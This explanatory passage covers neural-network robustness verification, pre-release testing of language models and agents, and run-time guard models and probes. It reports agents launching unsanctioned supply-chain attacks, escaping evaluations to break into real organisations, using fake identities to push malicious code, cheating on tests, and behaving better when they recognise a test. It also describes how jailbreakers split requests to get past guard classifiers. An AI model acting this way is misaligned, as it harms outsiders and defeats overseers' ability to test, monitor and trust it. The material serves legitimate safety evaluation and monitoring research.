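| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 3.6 million | 100 s | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 network | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 18 | 0 |
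| CIFAR-10, vision transformers | about 70,000 | 100 s | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| German road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 45 | 0 | 36 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The VGG-16 network is about 2,000 times as large as the transformers, but some of its queries allow only one pixel to change. Transformers also contain operations harder to bound than $\max(0, z)$. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks exclude queries that simple bounds could settle, so success rates on ordinary test images would be higher.

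The road-sign networks, which use weights of only +1 and −1 in most layers, classify 82 to 96 per cent of German test signs correctly. However, no verifier proved that their output would stay the same in any of the queries, which covered nine test images at perturbation budgets from 1 to 15.

### Can the verifier be wrong?

A proof can be false if the program that produced it has errors. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong result and awards 10 for a correct one, and eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty. Many penalties were for invalid counterexamples, which are easy to detect by running the network on them. False proofs are harder to detect because someone has to find a valid counterexample.

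On the transformer benchmark, the tool ACT claimed to have proven all 200 queries, against 123 for α,β-CROWN. No other tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. However, the benchmark's proposers had removed images for which a strong attack succeeded, so a program that always answered "proven" would probably have scored just as well. ACT also gave ten wrong results on other benchmarks. Its transformer results may be correct, but the competition offers little evidence that they are. Ladner and colleagues list proofs that others can check as a long-term goal for these tools.

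Rounding can also cause errors, because most verifiers' proofs assume exact arithmetic. Computers round after each operation, and different hardware or software may round differently. If the winning score's lead is extremely small, the deployed network could give a different answer from the one in the proof. PyRAT's developers say the tool accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU.

### What certification costs

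Developers can make proofs easier by including interval bounds in the training objective, so that the network learns weights that keep the bounds tight. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, Kaulen trained six networks in this way, which the competition report describes as state-of-the-art. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Images | Budget | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
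|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 8/255, the RobustBench leader is 73.71 per cent accurate under attack, which is higher than the certified networks' accuracy even without an attack. A new attack could lower the leader's figure, but it can't lower the certified accuracy of 35.49 per cent unless the verification was wrong.

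The undecided images also make networks hard to compare. At 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard network, but either could be the more robust. The wide network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28 to 74.61 per cent, and the standard network's from 66.04 to 72.62 per cent. The 2,994 undecided cases across all six networks took about 35 days of computing time.

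### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. It works for networks of any design because it doesn't trace bounds through the network. The certificate applies to this majority vote, not to the original classifier.

Suppose the noise follows a normal curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value, and the winning class has a probability $p > 0.5$ on a noisy copy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change with a Euclidean length below

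$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the vote, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

The formula works because changing the image by $\delta$ only shifts its noisy copies by the same amount. In the worst case, the shift lowers the winning probability from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a change of length 0.3 can lower it from 90 per cent to no less than 75 per cent, and a change must reach length 0.64 before it can remove the majority.

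Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a deep network, so the software estimates a lower limit from a sample of votes. The certificate therefore holds only with high confidence. Even if all 1,000 copies get the same answer, the lower limit at 99.9 per cent confidence is 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 at the same noise level. If all 100,000 copies in a larger sample get the same answer, the radius is 1.91. At 1,000 images a second, the larger sample would take 100 seconds per input, which is far too long for a car's camera.

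More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture, which usually lowers accuracy. The radius also guarantees only a small limit on the change to each pixel value when all of them can change. On a CIFAR-10 image, a Euclidean radius of 0.64 covers every change of up to about three brightness steps (3/255) per value. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius covers less than half a step per value.

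### Rejecting what cannot be certified

A deployed system can try to certify each input as it arrives and reject any it cannot certify. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a sign by at most $\epsilon$, and the system certifies that no further change of up to $\epsilon$ would alter the classifier's answer. The original picture is within $\epsilon$ of the altered one, so the classifier gives both the same answer. The attacker can still cause a rejection, but can't turn a correct answer into an accepted wrong one.

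Availability would fall substantially. With the standard CIFAR-10 network, the system would reject 38 per cent of the clean images that the network classifies correctly at 8/255, and 21 per cent at 2/255. Guaranteeing that an attack can't cause a rejection either would require a certificate for the clean image at twice the perturbation budget.

Such a system also has to be fast. Passing intervals through a network takes about as much computation as two ordinary inferences, but the resulting bounds are often too loose to prove that the output stays the same. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier in the 2026 competition, combines an attack with linear bounds. It found 120 of the 121 proofs that α,β-CROWN found for malware classifiers, so quick bounds may be enough for some well-trained networks. It found no proofs for the harder CIFAR-100 queries.

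### Comparing answers to similar inputs

A cheaper check looks only at inputs that the model has actually received. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, present Clemont, a monitor that stores every input with its answer. When a new input $x$ arrives, it searches for an earlier input $x_i$ with

$$d(x, x_i) \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x) \ne f(x_i).$$

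Clemont raises an alarm whenever near-copies get different answers, and it returns all the matching inputs for a person to examine. Blacklight, by contrast, flags any near-copy, even if the answer is the same. A Clemont alarm proves that the model isn't robust on that pair of inputs, but it doesn't show which answer is wrong. The absence of an alarm doesn't prove anything about inputs that the model has yet to receive.

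Gupta and colleagues tested the best and worst models on RobustBench with streams of images that included adversarial ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the violation rate was 0.948 for the undefended model and 0.196 for the robust one. The paper labels these numbers as percentages, but they are almost certainly fractions, because they match the accuracy each model loses under attack on RobustBench. The undefended model loses all 94.78 points and the robust one loses 20. This match also suggests that the stream contained the original of each attacked image. Real attackers have no reason to submit the original, so the monitor would catch far fewer attacks in practice.

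The search can be slow for large images. With about 10,000 ImageNet pictures, a search tree took 37.7 seconds per picture on one processor thread and 0.62 seconds on 16, with at least 65 gigabytes of memory. Comparing the new picture with every stored one was faster at this size, but the time this takes grows with the number of stored pictures.

Clemont can also compare pictures by content, using codes from a separate network that gives similar scenes similar codes. This can match a foggy copy to its original even when their pixels differ greatly. However, heavier corruption often produced fewer alarms, probably because the codes became too different to count as similar. With personal data, the same check can reveal that a lender's model treated two nearly identical applicants differently.

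### Wrong answers, rotations, patches and changed models

A certificate guarantees that no change within the budget will alter the classifier's answer, but that answer may be wrong. A classifier that labels every picture "30" would qualify for a certificate on every input at any budget. Certified rejection can therefore accept a confidently wrong answer to a clean picture.

Rotating a sign by a few degrees barely changes its appearance, but pixels along its edges can jump from black to white, so a certificate for changes of up to 8/255 per value doesn't cover the rotation. The MetaRoom benchmark in the 2026 competition handles camera movement by computing the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during the movement, then checking every image within those limits. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 queries and found counterexamples to six. But the movements were tiny, such as a rotation of 0.00025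 degrees or a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre. The limits also include images that no camera movement would produce, so a counterexample may not be a real failure.

Stickers also change an image by more than the usual budgets allow. Turning a black patch of 5 by 5 pixels white changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 8.7, many times the radius of 0.64 in the smoothing example. A verifier could instead let the pixels under the patch take any value and keep the rest fixed. On a CIFAR-10 image, such a patch can sit in 784 positions, and the certificate would have to cover them all.

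Even a seemingly minor change to the model invalidates the proof. In the two-unit network, lowering the constant from 1.5 to 0.9 makes the lead −0.1 at $x = 1$, which changes the certified answer. Fine-tuning, rounding the weights to fewer bits or a memory fault can have the same effect. Developers should store a hash of the weights with each certificate and repeat the verification after every update. Some verifiers, including NNV, can cover a range of weight values, which could allow for small changes in advance.

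For language models, it is difficult even to define a small change, because adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning while a paraphrase can preserve it with entirely different words. The safeNLP benchmark deals with this by converting sentences into vectors of 30 numbers. For each sentence, it uses the smallest box that contains the vectors of a set of generated variants, including paraphrases and versions with typing errors. The verifier must then prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. The benchmark has two such classifiers, one that recognises users asking whether they are talking to a robot and one that handles medical queries.

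α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 queries within 20 seconds each, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The classifiers have only about 4,000 parameters, and the proofs don't cover the much larger network that converts sentences into vectors. Some counterexamples may correspond to no real sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The proposers suggest using verified classifiers to screen inputs to larger language systems, but an attacker could still look for a harmful request whose vector lies outside every certified box.

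## Testing language models and agents before release

An image classifier has one correct answer for each picture, and a perturbation budget limits how far a tester may change the picture. With a language model, an attacker can write any prompt, and several different answers may be acceptable. If a user asks how burglars open locks, a model could reasonably refuse, explain the principle or recommend a better lock. An agent's output is a series of actions, perhaps several hundred commands, and the failure may be in just one of them. A grader, usually a program, therefore has to check each output and decide whether it counts as a failure, and it makes mistakes.

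### How a test run works

A test tool sends a set of attempts to the system under test, passes each output to a grader and reports the share that the grader marks as failures. An attempt can be a single prompt or a long task. Testers usually repeat each attempt because language models generate tokens partly at random and may fail only some of the time.

The free tool garak is modelled on network scanners, which send packets to a computer and analyse the responses. According to *garak* (2024), generators connect the tool to the system under test, probes send prompts, and detectors search the answers for failures. These probes and detectors are used for testing, unlike those that monitor a model in use. Buffs can alter the prompts before they reach the system, for instance by rewording them. A harness chooses which probes to run and passes the answers to the detectors.

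Microsoft's PyRIT is designed for attacks that may take several turns. A second language model can play the attacker, read each answer and write the next prompt. Converters disguise the prompts, for example by translating them. A scorer judges the answers, and the attack stops when it succeeds or runs out of turns.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released a testing tool called Inspect in 2024. An Inspect test combines a dataset of tasks, a solver that runs the model on them and a scorer. AISI lists tool use, multi-turn dialogue and grading by a model among Inspect's features. Agents can run commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should keep the effects away from other systems.

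The simplest graders look for phrases such as "I can't help" and count every other answer as a failure. They wrongly pass an answer that opens with a refusal and then gives the dangerous instructions. A language model given written criteria handles unexpected wording better, but it also makes errors.

Some tasks allow an exact check. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the agent has to find a secret string, the flag, and a program checks the answer. But a correct flag doesn't show how the agent got it, so successful cheating counts as skill unless someone checks the transcripts. AISI found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity evaluations, by taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a rate of 12.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

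### Grader errors and repeated attempts

If a model's true failure rate is $r$, and the grader has a detection rate $D$ and a false-positive rate $F$, the reported failure rate is

$$q = rD + (1-r)F.$$

Suppose a grader catches 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless outputs. If the model fails in 30 per cent of attempts, the grader flags 28.4 per cent, which is close to the true rate because the missed failures and false flags partly offset each other. If the model fails in 1 per cent of attempts, the grader flags 2.9 per cent, and about two thirds of those flags are false.

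A tester who knows the grader's error rates can recover the true rate:

$$r = \frac{q-F}{D-F}.$$

Automated grading works poorly for rare failures because false positives could account for all the failures it reports. If the grader wrongly flags somewhere between 1 and 3 per cent of harmless outputs, a reported failure rate of 2.9 per cent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to 2.1 per cent. To measure the false-positive rate to within one percentage point, people would have to grade about 750 harmless outputs by hand.

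Running more attempts reduces the random error but not the grader's bias. The bias can even grow if testers report the chance of at least one failure in $k$ attempts, a common measure because attackers can keep trying. With independent attempts, the same grader would give these results:

| Attempts | Model that fails 1% of the time, true result | Same model, reported | Model that never fails, reported |
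|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 25.3% | 18.3% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 94.6% | 86.7% |

After 100 attempts, the faultless model looks nearly as bad as the other one, so a person should check the reported failures before anyone publishes such a figure.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, used 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. The estimated success rate within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5 per cent against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0 per cent against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rate of a single attempt on Astra could be anywhere from 0.6 per cent, if all scenarios were equally hard, to 8.5 per cent, if some attacks always worked and the rest never did.

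Long agent tasks are expensive, so testers often run only a few attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts. The true success rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent.

### An attack nobody asked for

In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether models would try a supply-chain attack while trying to solve a hacking challenge. Such an attack plants malicious code in outside software that the target uses. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes 100 scenarios, which a language model wrote and AISI ran five times each. The instructions listed the networks the agent was allowed to attack. Earlier attempts had supposedly failed, and internet access appeared to be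 on by accident.

The tested model had no access to real systems. Another model, usually Anthropic's Opus 5, simulated the response to every command. Each run lasted up to 200 turns. Language models graded the transcripts, and researchers checked their judgements. AISI switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, which are guard models meant to block hacking.

GPT-6 Astra delivered malicious code to an outside project in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). If 500 runs were independent, the margin of error for Astra would be about 4 percentage points, rising to about 9 if the five runs of each scenario always ended the same way. The gap between Astra and Sol is too large for chance to explain in either case.

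How often Astra attacked depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. In the ten scenarios that had most often led it to attack in early tests, it completed the attack in 26 of 50 runs. After AISI added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49.

The testing software, Inspect, also affected the result. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82 per cent of runs. Inspect's standard automatic reply was "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement", and Astra treated this as approval in 44 per cent of runs. A human operator could have refused, so the results are most relevant to agents that work unsupervised.

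In an earlier version of the test, Astra showed the behaviour much less often, in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent), according to OpenAI's system card. AISI then made the simulation more realistic and improved its measurements, though it is unclear how much each change contributed to the rise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on eight models, reports rates of 32 per cent for Astra, 7 per cent for Sol and 60 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

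### Different tests, opposite results

OpenAI concluded from its own tests that Astra is better aligned than Sol, meaning that it sticks more closely to what its developers and users intend. AISI's test points the other way. The table compares some of the results, including one from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception:

| Tester | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
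|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attacking a planted service outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI | Trying to get around a warning or restriction | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI | Retrying or bypassing a blocked command | 5% | 0% |
| Apollo Research | Falsifying data labels | 36% | 0.17% |
| AISI | Delivering malicious code to an outside project | 6.3% | 29.2% |

These results are compatible because the tests offered different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions, which may have made Astra leave the planted service alone without making it equally careful with outside projects. AISI's simulation may also have affected the two models differently. In the follow-up, Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, while Sol did so in 24 per cent.

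OpenAI also tried to measure behaviour in ordinary work. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn and had both models continue it with simulated tools. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's as serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval. These flags are so rare that a false-positive rate of 0.06 per cent would produce about 33 for a faultless model.

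Astra's count might also be lower partly because the monitor missed failures that it would have caught in Sol. OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the models' reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information.

### What testing without safeguards shows

A test with the safeguards off shows what a model may do if they fail or an attacker gets past them. It doesn't measure the failure rate of the product, which has extra filters and monitors. For Astra, the rate would fall from 29.2 per cent to about 1.5 per cent if the classifiers stopped 95 per cent of the simulated attacks, and to 14.6 per cent if they stopped half. Souly and colleagues expect the safeguards would have blocked much of the behaviour, but they didn't measure how much.

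The rate measured without safeguards isn't an upper limit on the product's rate either. Some of AISI's runs ended while the model was stuck at an early stage of the attack, so longer runs might have produced more attacks. People also use models for tasks that no tester has thought of.

In AISI's Zero Energy test, models had to take over a simulated company network with strong security and no planted weakness. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives several reasons the result may not carry over to real companies: the models' safeguards and some Windows protections were off, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access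 than AISI had intended. The test is strong evidence that the models have the skills for such an attack, but it doesn't show that a customer could use them against a company with a working security team.

Testing the whole product can uncover faults that a test of the model alone would miss. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent with its protections in place and, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), found two previously unknown security weaknesses. The testers at first thought that OpenAI's protections made the weaknesses harmless. They then combined the weaknesses with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combination worked about half the time.

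### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30 per cent of the runs it takes to be real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 2 per cent of the test runs, the reported failure rate is 29.4 per cent. If it recognises 90 per cent, the reported rate is 3 per cent, though its behaviour in use is the same.

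Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that such evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run. In later tests by Apollo, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples, against 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At Astra's maximum effort, the figure was 50.6 per cent. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in these tests are not substantial evidence either way about its alignment.

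Järviniemi and colleagues had the same difficulty with Anthropic's newer models. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in 60 per cent of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent and Opus 5.5 in none. But the two later models also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. The lower attack rates could come from better alignment, greater awareness of being tested or both.

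Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse, because an agent that believes its target is simulated may attack something it would leave alone in reality. Souly and colleagues think this may explain some of Astra's attacks. They still consider the behaviour worrying, partly because Astra sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. The attacks also broke the rules of the task whether or not the targets were real.

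Testers can set aside the runs in which the model mentions a test. When OpenAI did this with its replayed coding tasks, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. However, this does not remove runs in which the model recognises the test without saying so in its reasoning. Testers can also make the test harder to recognise. OpenAI showed a language model pairs of continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked Astra's simulated version 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected for a perfect imitation.

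### When the test itself causes harm

In July 2026, agents in several cybersecurity tests attacked real organisations and people. OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Its investigation suggested that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

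Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its evaluations. Help Net Security attributes this to a configuration error that left a test environment belonging to an outside company, Irregular, connected to the internet. CyberScoop reporter Johnson quotes Anthropic as saying that other developers' models had been involved in related incidents in the same environment.

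AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 in-house runs of a hacking challenge. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm. The actions took place over three days before AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic.

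AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the cyber classifiers to measure the models' full abilities. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. OpenAI adds that AISI had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. AISI points out that some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

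Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues later replayed the situation with simulated tools and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. As they added more, the model more often answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs after they also added an explicit instruction not to. Testers therefore can't reliably predict what a model will do from its answers about what is real or allowed.

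After these incidents, testers did more to contain the agents. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run. It has also added checks that each task can be solved within the rules. OpenAI isolated its test systems more tightly and began to monitor all tool use by Astra models, including during training and evaluations. This monitoring alerts staff who can stop a run. A new Astra model must also pass alignment tests before OpenAI's staff can use it.

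AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access. This protects outsiders but makes the test less realistic, because a real attacker could download tools and look up information. Simulating every command, as in the supply-chain test, is safer still, but mistakes in the simulated replies can reveal to the model that it is being tested.

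## Monitoring language models and agents at run time

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but people can often get past that training with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make the model answer anyway. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet against automated jailbreak attempts that sought information about chemical weapons. The model blocked 14 per cent of the attempts by itself, and the system blocked more than 95 per cent when guard models were added.

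Suppose an employee asks an agent to read the week's emails from suppliers and pay the invoices that are due. The agent's developer can check this task at five points:

| Check | What it examines | When it can act |
|---|---|---|
| Input guard | The employee's request | Before the model starts |
| Probe | The model's activations | While the model reads or writes |
| Output guard | The answer so far | After any token, by stopping the rest |
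| Tool-call check | One proposed action, such as a payment | Before the action takes place |
| Sequence review | All the actions, often with the model's written reasoning | During the task or afterwards |

Early checks can prevent more harm, but later ones can draw on more evidence. An input guard has to classify a request before the model acts on it. A review of the agent's whole sequence of actions can take every email and payment into account, but by then the payments may already have gone through.

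### How guard models learn

A guard model is usually a language model that developers have retrained to classify text. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version of Meta's guard, which Meta built from a model with 7 billion parameters. Meta's red team, which usually attacks the company's models, labelled 13,997 prompts and responses as safe or as belonging to one of six harmful categories, such as criminal planning. Meta trained the guard on three quarters of these examples.

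The guard's input contains the list of categories with their descriptions, the conversation, and an instruction to classify either the user's message or the model's answer. The two need separate labels because a harmless question, such as how to buy a tiger, can get a harmful answer, such as advice to steal one from a zoo. The guard's first output token is "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of "unsafe" is the score.

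Developers can change the categories without retraining. To make this possible, Inan and colleagues removed the violated category from some training examples and changed the label to "safe", so that the guard would learn to apply only the categories it was given.

They measured average precision over all detection rates, where 1 is perfect:

| Test data | Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation service | Perspective API |
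|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's responses | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation data | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard had a clear lead only on Meta's data, which used the same categories as its training data. The scores also depend on how common harmful examples are. About 48 per cent of Meta's prompts were harmful, so random guessing would score about 0.48. Precision would be much lower on a service where one prompt in 10,000 is harmful. An operator cannot tell from these scores how many harmless requests the guard would block. Inan and colleagues say that they trained the guard only on English examples, and that instructions in the text it classifies may be able to manipulate it.

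### Training from written rules

Collecting and labelling new examples for each new danger takes time. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers learn from examples that language models generate from a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted topics in plain language. High-school chemistry is permitted, for instance, and acquiring restricted chemicals is not. Sharma and colleagues produce the training data in these steps:

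1. A model without safety training writes requests and answers for every topic, both permitted and restricted.
2. Another model removes accidental refusals.
3. Software rewords and translates the examples and applies known jailbreak techniques to them.
4. A language model generates further attacks.
5. The developers add harmless conversations, to reduce false alarms.

One guard classifies the input and another classifies the output. After each token, the output guard estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if this estimate exceeds a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.9 and the scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.95 and 0.3, the answer stops at the third token, even though the score would have fallen at the fourth. The system cannot withdraw the part of the answer that the user has already received.

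Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and an estimated 183 took an active part. Testers could earn up to $15,000 by finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if a language model judged it at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. In an estimated 4,720 hours of work (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417), no tester got answers to all ten questions. Nine of the 113 reports showed answers to more than six.

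However, the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict to use. The figure of 95 per cent comes from a later version that covered only chemical weapons and was tested only against automated attacks. That version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 per cent. The rise in refusals was a net increase of about 19 in 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. With rules for all four kinds of weapon, the improved method refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic.

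Anthropic has since said that participants in a bug-bounty programme found one universal jailbreak. Faults in the surrounding software can also make a good guard ineffective. In the first programme, an error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output guard raised an alarm.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Testers later got past the separate guards by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the model word its answer so that it looked harmless when read without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two guards with an exchange classifier, which examines the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This increased the guards' computation by 50 per cent.

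To reduce the cost, they put a cheaper classifier in front. It examines every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the expensive classifier. If the two cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per exchange, and the first passes on a share $e$, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2 .$$

In their system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10 per cent of exchanges on to it. If the second uses 1 unit per exchange, the average is $0.33 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.43$, a saving of 57 per cent. The first classifier accounts for over three quarters of that average, so they replaced it with a probe, which uses almost no compute. The probe passed on 5.5 per cent of exchanges, which reduces the average to 0.055, about an eighth of the previous figure. This agrees with the reduction they report.

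When the second check examines only the inputs that the first one flags, it can't catch an attack that the first one misses. If the first catches 98 per cent of attacks and the second catches 90 per cent of those, the system catches about 88 per cent. Developers therefore set a low threshold for flagging inputs in the first check. Its false alarms use some computation, but the system refuses a request only if the second check also flags it.

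Cunningham and colleagues ran a similar bounty programme for four systems. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack answered more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | Relative computation | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
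| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and well supported. Anthropic estimates that the last system would add about 1 per cent to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. The evidence that the last system is more robust than the first is weaker. If the two were equally robust and attempts were independent, a result at least this favourable to the last would still occur about 15 per cent of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, which is better evidence that they improve on the first. The comparison is rough, because the guarded model, the questions and the rewards changed between programmes.

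Nobody in the programmes found an attack that got either of the last two systems to answer all eight questions in enough detail. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort. The final system withstood about 1,700 hours of attacks, but this doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak.

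The 0.05 per cent refusal rate is 87 per cent lower than the 0.38 per cent of 2025, as Anthropic says, but about 32 per cent lower than the rate of the older design in the same table. The version with two classifiers refused even less. The 0.05 per cent counts every refusal in a one-month trial, some of which may have been justified. At that rate, a service with a million exchanges a day would refuse about 500 of them.

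A jailbreak that gets past the safeguards may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such jailbreaks on difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent with one and 49 per cent with the other. The size of the difference between the two results worries them because it suggests that other jailbreaks could reduce accuracy less.

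### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies the model's activations at a token by learned weights and adds up the results. With $h_t$ for the activations at token $t$, $w$ for the weights and $b$ for a constant,

$$z_t = w^\top h_t + b, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}},$$

where $p_t$ is the estimated probability of harm. Take three activations of 4, 1 and 0.5, with weights of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.4 and a constant of −1.5. The sum $z_t$ is $3.2 + 0.5 - 0.2 - 1.5 = 2$, which gives a probability of 88 per cent.

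The model already computes its activations, so a probe that reads them adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

A single token can produce a high score $z_t$ by chance, so the scores are averaged over 16 tokens in training. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −3, the average is −2.3, which gives a probability of only 9 per cent. At run time, a moving average serves the same purpose and uses less memory.

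Training also has to allow for harmful answers that begin harmlessly. Suppose two answers start with the same introduction, but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. The training label applies to the whole answer, so ordinary training would push the probe towards 50 per cent on the shared introduction. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}},$$

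where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ a constant, here 1. A token with a score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with −3. The probe can give the introduction a low score at little cost, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless answer has a large penalty.

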